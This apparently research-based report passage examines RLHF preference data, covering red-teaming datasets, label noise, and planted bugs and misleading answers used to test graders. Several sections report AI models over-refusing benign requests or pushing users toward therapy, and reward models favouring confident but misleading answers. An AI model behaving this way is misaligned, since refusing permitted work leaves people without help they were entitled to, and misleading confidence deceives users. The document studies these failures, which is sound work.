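Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the resulting dataset. They sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten groups by topic, including theft, drugs, violence, privacy and racist language. They labelled one group irrelevant because its prompts were unlikely to provoke anything harmful. One worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no labels for severity, so a comparison about soup counts as much in training as one about violence.

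The audit also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness prompts. A reward model could therefore learn to associate some groups with harm, even if workers judged every pair of replies correctly. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained small models on the dataset, the models refused safe questions about some groups far more often than about others.

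Even one person's judgements may be inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often produce an answer on the spot without having a settled opinion. In an analysis of two RLHF datasets, they removed the most inconsistent annotators, and the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### The less harmful reply is often still harmful

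Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the preferred replies, a tenth of the harmlessness data. They accepted the workers' ideas of harm and checked only whether the model had declined to go along with the attack. In 11.8% of cases it had refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. In 44.5% it had failed to perform, for instance by producing nonsense, repeating the question or not understanding it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the other reply was worse. Only one researcher classified each conversation, so the boundaries between the groups are uncertain, but the overall pattern would hold even if many of the classifications were wrong.

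The figures fit how the data was collected, since workers were attacking a model with little safety training and kept the worse reply at every turn. Both replies in a pair were harmful 43.7% of the time. If the two were harmful independently, about 66% of single replies would be harmful (0.66² ≈ 0.44). The true rate is probably lower, because two replies that follow the same conversation are likely to be harmful together, but it is still well above the 20% in the example.

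Other safety datasets also contain many pairs in which both replies are unsafe. *Negating Negatives* (2024) reports that this is true of 47% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset, and Meta reported 35% for the data behind its Llama 2 models. *Negating Negatives* also reports that 8% of the preferred replies in Anthropic's dataset are toxic. Chehbouni and colleagues' figure of 43.7% covers only the harmlessness part, which is about 27% of the dataset, so it amounts to about 12% of all preferred replies. Their readers also counted explicit answers to harmful requests, which may contain no toxic language.

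A harmful preferred reply isn't a labelling error, and how much it matters depends on how a developer uses the data. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward model can learn from a pair of bad replies that one is less bad without learning that either is good. Harmful preferred replies become a problem when a developer treats them as good examples to imitate. Chehbouni and colleagues did this in their training experiments, following a common recipe that first trains the language model to reproduce the preferred replies and then uses the comparisons. Liu and colleagues therefore dropped every pair with a toxic preferred reply from their cleaned version of the data. A later variant, HH-Golden, keeps the prompts and replaces the preferred replies with better ones.

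Non-answers cause a different problem, because even correct labels can have an undesirable effect. If a worker attacks the model and gets one toxic reply and one nonsensical reply, the worker correctly chooses the toxic one as more harmful. From thousands of such pairs, the reward model can learn to give high scores to replies that fail to answer.

### How many labels are wrong

To check the labels, Bai and colleagues compared their own judgements with the workers' on about 320 comparisons. They agreed about 63% of the time, whereas choosing at random would give 50% agreement. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the workers' labels would be wrong. If both groups were equally reliable and made their mistakes independently, each would be right about 75% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63).

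The sample is small enough that chance could move the figure by about five percentage points in either direction. It also mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, so there is no separate figure for the adversarial task. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was harder than average, because their reward models did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

Later researchers looked for bad labels by comparing them with a trained model's scores. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) scored all 160,800 public pairs with an open-source reward model that had already been trained on them. The model still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) reports 25% disagreement in a similar exercise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports an automatic check that flagged 39% of labels as suspicious.

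A reward model can disagree with a label because the label is wrong, because the two replies are almost equally good, or because the reward model is poor, so these figures are not label error rates. The first two figures also largely agree with Anthropic's original results, in which the final reward model predicted 74% of the held-out labels on replies from the starting model. Close calls are probably common in this dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that the paired replies in Anthropic's data are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with model-generated ratings. When the researchers flipped labels on purpose, reward models trained on Anthropic's data also lost confidence faster than most, which they took as a sign that the labels were noisier to begin with.

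Revel and colleagues also compared the human labels with GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 86% of the labels that the reward model agreed with both before and after training on the dataset, but with only 34% of those that the reward model disagreed with both times. A labelling mistake is more plausible when two separately trained models disagree with the same label. But GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while the workers who attacked the model judged harm alone, so for some pairs the criteria were different.

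*RLTHF* provides more direct evidence from an experiment that flipped the 25% of labels that conflicted with the reward model, then trained one policy on the original data and another on the flipped data. The policy trained on the flipped data beat the model from before preference training more often than the other policy did. Flipping therefore probably corrected more labels than it made wrong. It also made the data more consistent, which might help a policy even where the original label was a reasonable minority view.

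Despite this noise, the reward model learned to prefer harmless text. Revel and colleagues estimated the effect of harmlessness on a reply's score, holding 18 other features constant. The model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text before training on the dataset, and 2.09 points higher afterwards. However, most of these studies pool the two datasets, and nearly three quarters of the pairs are about helpfulness, so they can't show whether picking the more harmful reply produces better or worse labels than picking the more helpful one.

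### Whether developers still collect such labels

Researchers still train on the 2022 data. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to correct noisy preference labels, uses both the original dataset and HH-Golden in its experiments. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Bai and colleagues' work. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the dataset to test general methods of learning from preferences.

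Developers' own reports give less detail. A passage from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, lists preference selection and adversarial testing as separate items among the jobs of the company's outside workers. It does not specify whether workers who attack a model also compare its replies, or whether they pick the better or the worse one.

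## Why examples of bad replies teach refusal better than good answers

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies trained with RLHF gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. For example, these policies recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained the policies too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

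The reward model's scores supported the same conclusion. During training, the researchers compared the scores of a policy's replies to new prompts with the scores of the replies in their comparison data. For ordinary requests, the policy's scores stayed within the usual range of the data, which left room for improvement. For red-teaming prompts, the policy's scores reached the upper tail, where the data had few examples.

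The policy can score that well just by recognising a harmful request and replying "I can't answer that", which Bai and colleagues expected to be easier to learn than being helpful. More harmlessness data of the same kind would not have changed this, because if a bare refusal is the least harmful reply, no other reply can beat it. Workers had always kept the more harmful reply, so the data contained few skilful replies to harmful requests, and the reward model could learn what the policy should avoid but not what it should do instead.

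### Where the probability goes

Suppose a language model responds to a harmful request with a harmful reply 50% of the time, a bare refusal 30% of the time, and a careful answer that explains the danger and offers safe help 20% of the time. Labellers have marked the harmful reply as worse than each of the other two, but they haven't compared those two with each other, so assume the reward model scores them equally.

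RLHF multiplies each probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales. If the harmful reply's score is low enough, its probability drops to almost nothing and the other two divide the total between them:

- refusal: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6
- careful answer: 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4

The refusal and the better answer are both twice as likely as before, and the refusal is still 1.5 times as likely as the better answer. Nothing in the data favours the better answer, so whichever reply was more likely at the start stays more likely.

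The scores are unlikely to be exactly equal, though, and a very small difference can matter. Bai and colleagues set λ, the strength of the drift penalty, to 0.001. At that setting, the formula raises the share of refusals from 60% to 99% if the refusal scores just 0.004 higher than the careful answer. A gap of that size means the reward model predicts that labellers would prefer the refusal 50.1% of the time. Real training stops well before the policy reaches the formula's optimum, but it moves the policy in that direction.

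Other training methods lower the probability of a bad reply directly. A language model gives each option a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, work out how the logits move when training penalises an option b. If π is an option's current probability, the changes are proportional to

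- −π(b) × (1 − π(b)) for the penalised option
- π(v) × π(b) for every other option v

In the example, the harmful reply's logit falls by 0.25, while the refusal's rises by 0.15 and the careful answer's by 0.10. The refusal gains more because it was already more likely, so its lead grows with every step. If training continues in small steps until the harmful reply's probability is down to 1%, the careful answer's probability first rises to about 28%, then falls to about 17% as the refusal's rises to about 82%. This calculation treats each reply as a single option with its own logit. A real model builds replies word by word and uses the same parameters for all of them, so the figures are only illustrative.

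*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It proves that, in a simple model of this kind, the most likely option other than the penalised one always gains probability, and that the effect is stronger when the penalised option was already unlikely. *SPS* (2026) reports the same effect in reinforcement learning. If a developer keeps penalising a failure that the policy has almost stopped producing, the penalty may therefore do little to reduce the failure and mostly make the policy's most likely reply even more likely.

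### When the preferred reply loses too

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the policy's own change in probability as the score:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability of reply y under the current policy, π_ref(y) is its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the policy before training, and β is a constant. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss, which falls as the preferred reply's score rises relative to the rejected reply's.

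In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss depends only on how much training changes the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected reply's, so it can fall while both replies become less likely. Suppose β = 1 and a labeller preferred a refusal to a harmful reply. If training cuts the refusal's probability from 0.3 to 0.15 and the harmful reply's from 0.5 to 0.05, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, while the total probability of all other replies rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The loss is the same whether that probability goes to careful answers or to something worse than either reply in the pair.

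Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show that training a model to prefer one reply to another sometimes makes a worse reply more likely. They trained small models on a single question with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. They then tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests with this kind of training, and its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

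According to their analysis, the preferred reply tends to lose more probability when the model has similar internal representations of the two replies, as it might for two differently worded refusals. Removing the pairs whose replies were most similar prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred replies. Rejected replies therefore don't reliably teach refusal in DPO. The three-option example assumed that the replies were separate, but when two replies share much of their internal representation, making one less likely can also make the other less likely.

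### Training on bad replies alone

If lowering the probability of a bad answer mostly raises the probability of answers the model already favours, negative examples should work best when those answers are good, as they often are in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 problems, updating them only on their wrong answers. One of them, Qwen3-4B, can work with or without written-out reasoning. After training with reasoning switched off, it solved 94.0% of test problems at the first attempt. A standard algorithm that learns from both right and wrong answers reached 93.9%, and the original model with reasoning switched on reached 94.5%. Training only on right answers did not help. The model already had the ability to solve the problems, and making its mistakes less likely was enough to bring it out.

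Bad examples don't have this advantage everywhere. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that right and wrong answers were about equally useful where a model was already strong, but that right answers were more robust where it lacked expertise. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that using either kind alone damages reasoning.

*Negating Negatives* applies the idea to harmful replies. Its method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O), keeps the replies that people rejected and discards the ones they preferred, which are often harmful too. It replaces the discarded replies with several of the model's own replies to the same prompt (11 in the main experiment). The loss is like DPO's, except that the preferred side is an average over the model's own replies. Including them is meant to stop the model from losing useful abilities while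 it learns to avoid the rejected text.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, with about 14,000 human comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF or with parts of them. Two existing reward models then scored the results for harmfulness and helpfulness. The units are arbitrary, but lower harmfulness and higher helpfulness are better.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
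| None | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| DPO on human comparisons | −1.02 | −13.39 |
| Rejected replies only, no anchors | −0.91 | −13.49 |
| D2O, anchors written without special instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 |

Adding the human-preferred replies made almost no difference, as the second and third rows show. This fits the finding that many preferred replies in such datasets are unsafe.

But D2O doesn't really learn from bad replies alone. It contrasts them with anchors, which are replies the model wrote when given various instructions, including moral ones. When the model wrote the anchors without these instructions, harmfulness barely fell, and the result was worse than with no anchors at all, presumably because the model was learning to reproduce its own harmful text. Most of the benefit depended on contrasting the bad replies with better replies that no person had picked.

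Helpfulness fell in every trained version in the table. A further experiment on another model, Phi-3-mini, used better anchors, which GPT-4o had helped to filter. Harmfulness hardly changed, going from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. Bai and colleagues' diagnosis would predict this, because the bad replies had already taught the model what to avoid and the good ones mainly taught it what to do instead.

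### Giving the better answer a way to win

Bai and colleagues partly fixed their over-cautious policies by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. This corrects the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but doesn't show the model how to handle a harmful request well. To collect examples of that, they planned to have workers choose the best reply, with clearer instructions than in the early trials that had confused people.

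The question workers are asked matters as well as which reply they pick. If two replies come independently from the policy in the example, there is a 12% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.2) that one is a refusal and the other a careful answer. Workers asked which is more harmful can hardly choose the refusal. At best they call it a tie, and the researchers discard the comparison. If the question is instead which reply is better overall, workers can choose the careful answer. These pairs then supply the missing preference, though a policy that rarely writes careful answers will produce few of them.

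For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta instead trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. With separate models, a rule learned from attacks doesn't distort the helpfulness score, but the developer must decide which score to use for each prompt, and can still choose the wrong one for a harmless question that looks dangerous. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta also trained on borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) proposes rewarding replies to harmless prompts with the average of two scores, one from a reward model for helpfulness and one from a language model that checks whether the reply is a refusal.

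Borderline prompts teach a model to answer harmless questions, but many requests are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, which was trained to either comply or refuse. Given two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material, o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one whose wording sounded slightly more suspicious. A model trained this way can both refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones.

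Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead of the request:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safe alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal. In the earlier example, suppose the harmful reply scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, the bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and the careful answer 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the careful answer now scores higher than the refusal, and training pushes the model to reverse their order.

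To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in method: one used the new method, and the other learned to either comply or refuse. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and another model graded the replies. The new method's replies were safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Among safe replies, the new method's were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly more helpful for benign prompts and those with unclear intent.

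The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 point, safety information 2, and useful alternatives 3. A model trained to offer alternatives is bound to score higher. The benign prompts matter more for over-refusal, and the improvement on them was small.

People preferred the new replies too. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%; the rest were ties. This is good evidence that a developer can reward better replies to risky requests without making them less safe. It doesn't show that the reward has to come from labellers comparing pairs, since here trained graders working from a written policy supplied it.

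### How often current models over-refuse

A typical test of over-refusal asks harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", an example from *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026). On developers' own tests, current models rarely fail. The system card that Anthropic published in September 2026 reports results for harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with and without the standing instructions that its models receive on the claude.ai website:

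| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests: without / with instructions | Refusals of benign requests: without / with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% / 99.53% | 0% / 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% / 98.54% | 0.09% / 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% / 99.20% | 0.59% / 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% / 99.54% | 0.01% / 0.59% |

For all four models, the instructions made replies to harmful requests safer but also increased refusals of benign ones. The old trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusal remains, but at a much lower level. It is less consistent when comparing models with each other. Without the instructions, Fable 5.1 refused the fewest benign requests and gave harmless replies to the smallest share of harmful ones, but Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures.

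An independent test found few refusals on the older public benchmarks too. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten benchmarks to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Jordan describes the classic over-refusal benchmarks as close to saturated, meaning they leave little room for improvement. Some refusals were also a matter of chance. When Jordan repeated the refused prompts four times, leaving out the harmful ones, each model refused between 9 and 144 prompts on some tries but not on others.

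The remaining refusals also seem to depend less on the topic than refusals did in 2022. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic; 263 were no longer refused. But tests that count refusals can miss the behaviour that Bai and colleagues first noticed, because they may not count advice to see a therapist as a refusal.

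Models that take spoken input refuse harmless requests more often. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports average over-refusal rates of 66.2% for Gemini-2.5 and 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni. The rates fell when the researchers added a written description of the background.

Some refusals come from separate classifiers that developers run to block requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Better comparisons between replies would not remove these refusals, because they don't come from the model's training. The figures in Anthropic's table exclude them, and Jordan logged them separately from the models' own refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5, an older model answered in its place on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and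 cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but that it still accepts some false alarms as a safety margin. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra itself to refuse a broader range of ambiguous requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people can get different answers to the same harmless question.

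## Writing flawed answers to train and test graders

When labellers write flawed answers themselves, the developer knows what the flaws are and can use them to test graders. The labellers can make each flaw as subtle as the test requires, without waiting for a model to produce one.

The election question that Bai and colleagues' reward models got wrong came from a test of this kind, which pairs answers that differ in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Their reward model picked the better answer in 86% of the pairs, well above the mean human score of 75% that other researchers had reported. But it was confidently wrong about three pairs, including the election question, and each time it scored a thorough-sounding but misleading answer higher than an admission of ignorance. The misleading answer about elections gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs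 to win out of 538.

The labels could be to blame as well as the reward model's unfamiliarity with human-written text. The researchers had told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to favour a confident, detailed answer whoever wrote it. If so, adding human-written text to the training data would help only if the people judging it knew where the errors were.

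### Summaries written to mislead

Two OpenAI studies gave labellers that knowledge by having them plant the errors. The first, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a model that writes critiques can help people notice flaws in a summary. Labellers read a story or article, wrote questions about it, and answered each with a short summary of the relevant material. The full dataset has more than 6,000 questions on over 2,000 passages.

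For some questions, the same labeller also wrote a misleading answer. The instructions asked for an answer that was clearly wrong but would take readers a long time to recognise as such. It could contradict something hard to find or only implied in the text, or leave out an important detail that readers would easily overlook. The flaw was supposed to be severe, and the labeller wrote down what it was.

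Other labellers then each listed every problem they could find in one answer to a question. Each question had three answers: one from the model, one from an honest labeller and one that was misleading. Two labellers checked each answer, one working alone and the other with eight critiques written by the model, so each question needed six labellers. They had no time limit.

Labellers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those with critiques found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the errors are independent, the 18-point difference has a standard error of about seven points (√(5² + 5²)), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

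Labellers criticised 54% of the model's own answers when working alone and 78% when they had help. With help, they may have noticed more real flaws or accepted more plausible but mistaken critiques, and the planted flaws were needed to tell which. The people who wrote the misleading answers checked the critiques of them, and judged 73% valid when labellers worked alone and 71% when they had help. The number of valid critiques per answer rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. Help therefore led labellers to more real flaws without making them noticeably less careful.

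The writers also accepted some criticisms of flaws they had not planted, averaging 0.18 per answer without help and 0.24 with it. A grader that reports a different flaw from the planted one may therefore still be right. Missing the planted flaw is clearly a failure, but someone has to check any other objection before counting it as a false alarm.

Unaided labellers missed 73% of the planted flaws, even though the researchers had told them to be thorough. The writers had designed these flaws to be missed, so the figure does not measure how often labellers miss ordinary errors.

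### Bugs inserted into code

Saunders and colleagues mostly trained their model on critiques of model-written answers and used the misleading answers for testing. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted errors for training as well. They took programming questions and ChatGPT's answers from OpenAI's training pipeline and had contractors insert subtle bugs into the answers. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. About 7,300 answers came with such a description, judging by the total and average text lengths in the paper's appendix.

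Contractors could also run a critic, a model that looks for bugs. They were supposed to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability c, the bug passes this check with probability

1 − c³

A bug that the critic catches 80% of the time still passes in about 49% of cases, so the rule mainly excludes bugs that the critic almost always finds. The researchers did not strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the critics to find. They replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors had to fool newer versions, as Dinan and colleagues' labellers had to fool each new detector.

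After planting a bug, the contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one the contractor's own description of the bug. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. The rankings were ordinary preference comparisons, except that the person making them knew about at least one real bug. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to refer to. They tended to overrate their own descriptions, though they sometimes preferred a model's critique.

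McAleese and colleagues compared the critics with people by having contractors review code in which others had planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did. The researchers thought the main reason was that the contractors made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

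More comments also mean more false ones. The model critics invented more problems than people did and complained more about trivial details. A score based only on planted bugs would reward a critic for listing everything that might be wrong, so the researchers asked raters about invented problems and trivial complaints separately. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than the model did alone.

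### How well planted errors predict performance on natural ones

McAleese and colleagues also tested their critics on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. These came from ordinary labelling tasks in which a rater had given the code a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

| | Planted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers knew about the bug | A contractor inserted it | A rater had noticed it |
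| Difficulty for human reviewers | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Model critiques preferred to human ones | More than 80% | 63% |

Raters still preferred the model's critiques on natural bugs, but by odds of about 1.7 to 1, compared with at least 4 to 1 on planted bugs. A developer who tested only on planted bugs would therefore have overestimated the critic's advantage. The natural bugs were also unrepresentative, because a person had already caught every one of them. This probably made them easier for human reviewers and left the critic less room to do better.

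The training data also influenced which errors the critic looked for. Before the researchers added a search step that produced longer critiques, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. A contractor told to insert a subtle bug might change where a loop stops, for instance, and practice at finding such bugs may not help a critic notice that a model has misunderstood what the program is for.

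Even so, training on planted bugs improved performance on natural ones. ChatGPT had received much more training than CriticGPT, so McAleese and colleagues also compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale. CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer false claims. The researchers also trained critics only on unaltered code, and these critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspected that raters disagreed too often when they had no known bug as a reference, which produced a worse reward model. GPT-4 scored this last comparison, so the evidence is weaker than a human evaluation, but it suggests that reliable labels mattered more than natural errors for this task.

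A grader might also learn to recognise the person who planted the error, or signs that someone has edited the text. Saunders and colleagues were similarly concerned that their own graders might identify a labeller's writing style and infer that this labeller's answers tend to be worse. Their pairs of honest and misleading answers reduce this risk because the same person wrote both answers to each question. The labeller may still write differently when trying to deceive, for example by adding detail to hide an omission.

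McAleese and colleagues checked for signs of editing by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, so the edits left no obvious trace. Larger models did better, but they could have been detecting the bugs, the style of the edits or both. A stricter test would also have contractors make harmless edits of about the same size, so that signs of editing would not reveal whether the code had a bug. Vidgen and colleagues' labellers did something similar, making small edits that turned hateful text harmless or harmless text hateful.

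Planting errors also changes how common they are in the test set. Suppose a grader catches 80% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If half the test answers contain a planted flaw, about 89% of the answers it flags are flawed. If only 5% of answers are flawed in normal use, that share falls to about 30%, even though the grader's error rates haven't changed. A developer can correct for this by also testing the grader on ordinary answers, but needs to know which of those are sound.

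People often miss the errors that occur naturally in a model's answers, which makes it hard to test a critic on them. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the critic had selected the suspicious answers and its critique may have influenced the reviewers. Still, a developer who assumed that all the "flawless" answers were sound would have marked the critic wrong for finding real errors.

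For some tasks, a computer can label natural errors reliably. McAleese and colleagues collected many ChatGPT solutions to each of a set of difficult competition problems, so that they could find convincing wrong ones, and ran tests to see which solutions worked. Contractors then had 20 minutes to choose the working solution from a pair, without running the code. An early version of the critic did not help them significantly. These cases were unusually hard, but people need the most help with such cases. Success on planted bugs therefore didn't guarantee success on the most deceptive natural ones. Where tests like these exist, a developer can train on planted errors and still measure the result on natural ones.

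### Answer pairs for testing graders

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a fixed set of 419 answer pairs that can be used to test many graders. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. The researchers adapted 100 pairs from existing datasets and made the other 319 adversarial, so that the wrong answer often looks better. They wrote only 46 of the adversarial pairs entirely by hand.

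To make most of the other wrong answers, the researchers took an instruction, found or generated a similar one, and used a good answer to the second as the wrong answer to the first. In the largest group, the right answer came from a weak model and the wrong one usually came from a stronger model, so the wrong one tended to be better written. Nobody had to insert an error, so the wrong answer contains no clumsy edit that could give it away. However, a grader trained on such pairs could learn to prefer whichever answer is less polished.

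The researchers then had four graders based on ChatGPT judge each candidate pair twice, once with the answers in each order. They discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right, and checked and corrected the rest by hand. Colleagues who had not built the set agreed on 75 of 80 sampled pairs (94%), compared with 63% agreement for MT-Bench, an earlier set based on people's general preferences. A grader's errors on LLMBar are therefore unlikely to be reasonable differences of opinion.

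With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the natural pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Better prompts raised its score on the adversarial pairs to 82.8%. A reward model trained on human preferences scored 70.0% on the natural pairs and 38.0% on the adversarial ones, where guessing would score about 50%. These graders are now old, but testing them only on the natural pairs would have missed how much worse they did on the adversarial ones.

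Newer benchmarks for reward models combine deliberate flaws with natural ones. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) present 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. The table shows how they obtained the wrong answers in five of the benchmark's six parts. It also gives scores for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest overall score in their paper, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model prompted to act as a grader.

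| Part | Source of wrong answers | Check on the labels | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Natural errors, and models told to make subtle ones | Two models must agree | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | Natural errors | A program, then people | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | Natural errors | Majority vote, then people | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | Natural and deliberate failures | Written criteria and people | 96.7% | 88.1% |
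| Focus | Models given an altered prompt | People checked the method, not every item | 98.4% | 80.5% |

The Focus part uses LLMBar's method of making wrong answers, which is to answer a slightly different question, and the Skywork model gets almost all of this part right. It does much worse on precise instructions, such as answering without using the letter u, where the errors are natural and a program can check them. The parts test different skills, so this does not prove that natural errors are harder in general. But the Skywork model beats Gemini by 18 points on Focus and loses to it by 12 on mathematics, so a high score on wrong answers constructed one way is little evidence of how well a model will do on those constructed in other ways.

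RewardBench 2 is also harder than its widely used predecessor, RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that a small grader, Qwen3-4B, scored 80.4% on the old benchmark and 55.8% on the new one. Some of the drop comes from the format, because guessing scores 50% with two answers and 25% with four. On a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the results are 61 and 41, still a large drop.

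RM-Bench tests whether a grader can ignore style. Each comparison has easy, normal and hard versions, and in the hard version style favours the wrong answer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results in which an older reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scored 88.9% on the easy version and 42.1% on the hard one. The best model listed, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, scored 97.6% and 93.5%, with an average of 96.0% across all three versions. Reward models can therefore learn to resist the kinds of style that misled earlier ones, at least those this benchmark tests.

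Other benchmarks use tasks whose outcome someone can check. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it as testing factual and logical correctness rather than subjective preference. *OSReward* (2026) shows 27 models the record of an AI system using a computer and asks whether the system completed its task. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate.

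Natural answers are less useful when no such check exists, because many pairs do not differ in the quality being tested. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 2,205 pairs of ordinary model replies in seven languages and called 72.4% of them ties on truthfulness and 94.6% ties on safety. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the human verdicts across five criteria, but always giving the most common verdict would have matched 66.0%.

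The ties also make natural pairs expensive. Annotators earned an average of $25 an hour and took about 12 minutes per pair, so each pair cost about $5. Only 27.6% of pairs differed in truthfulness, which raises the cost to about $18 for each pair that could test whether a grader prefers the more truthful reply. A pair that could do the same for safety cost about $93. The $5 also paid for verdicts on the other criteria, so these figures overstate the cost of a benchmark that uses all five. When labellers plant errors instead, every successful attempt produces a usable pair.

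## Searching for rare failures and measuring how hard they are to find

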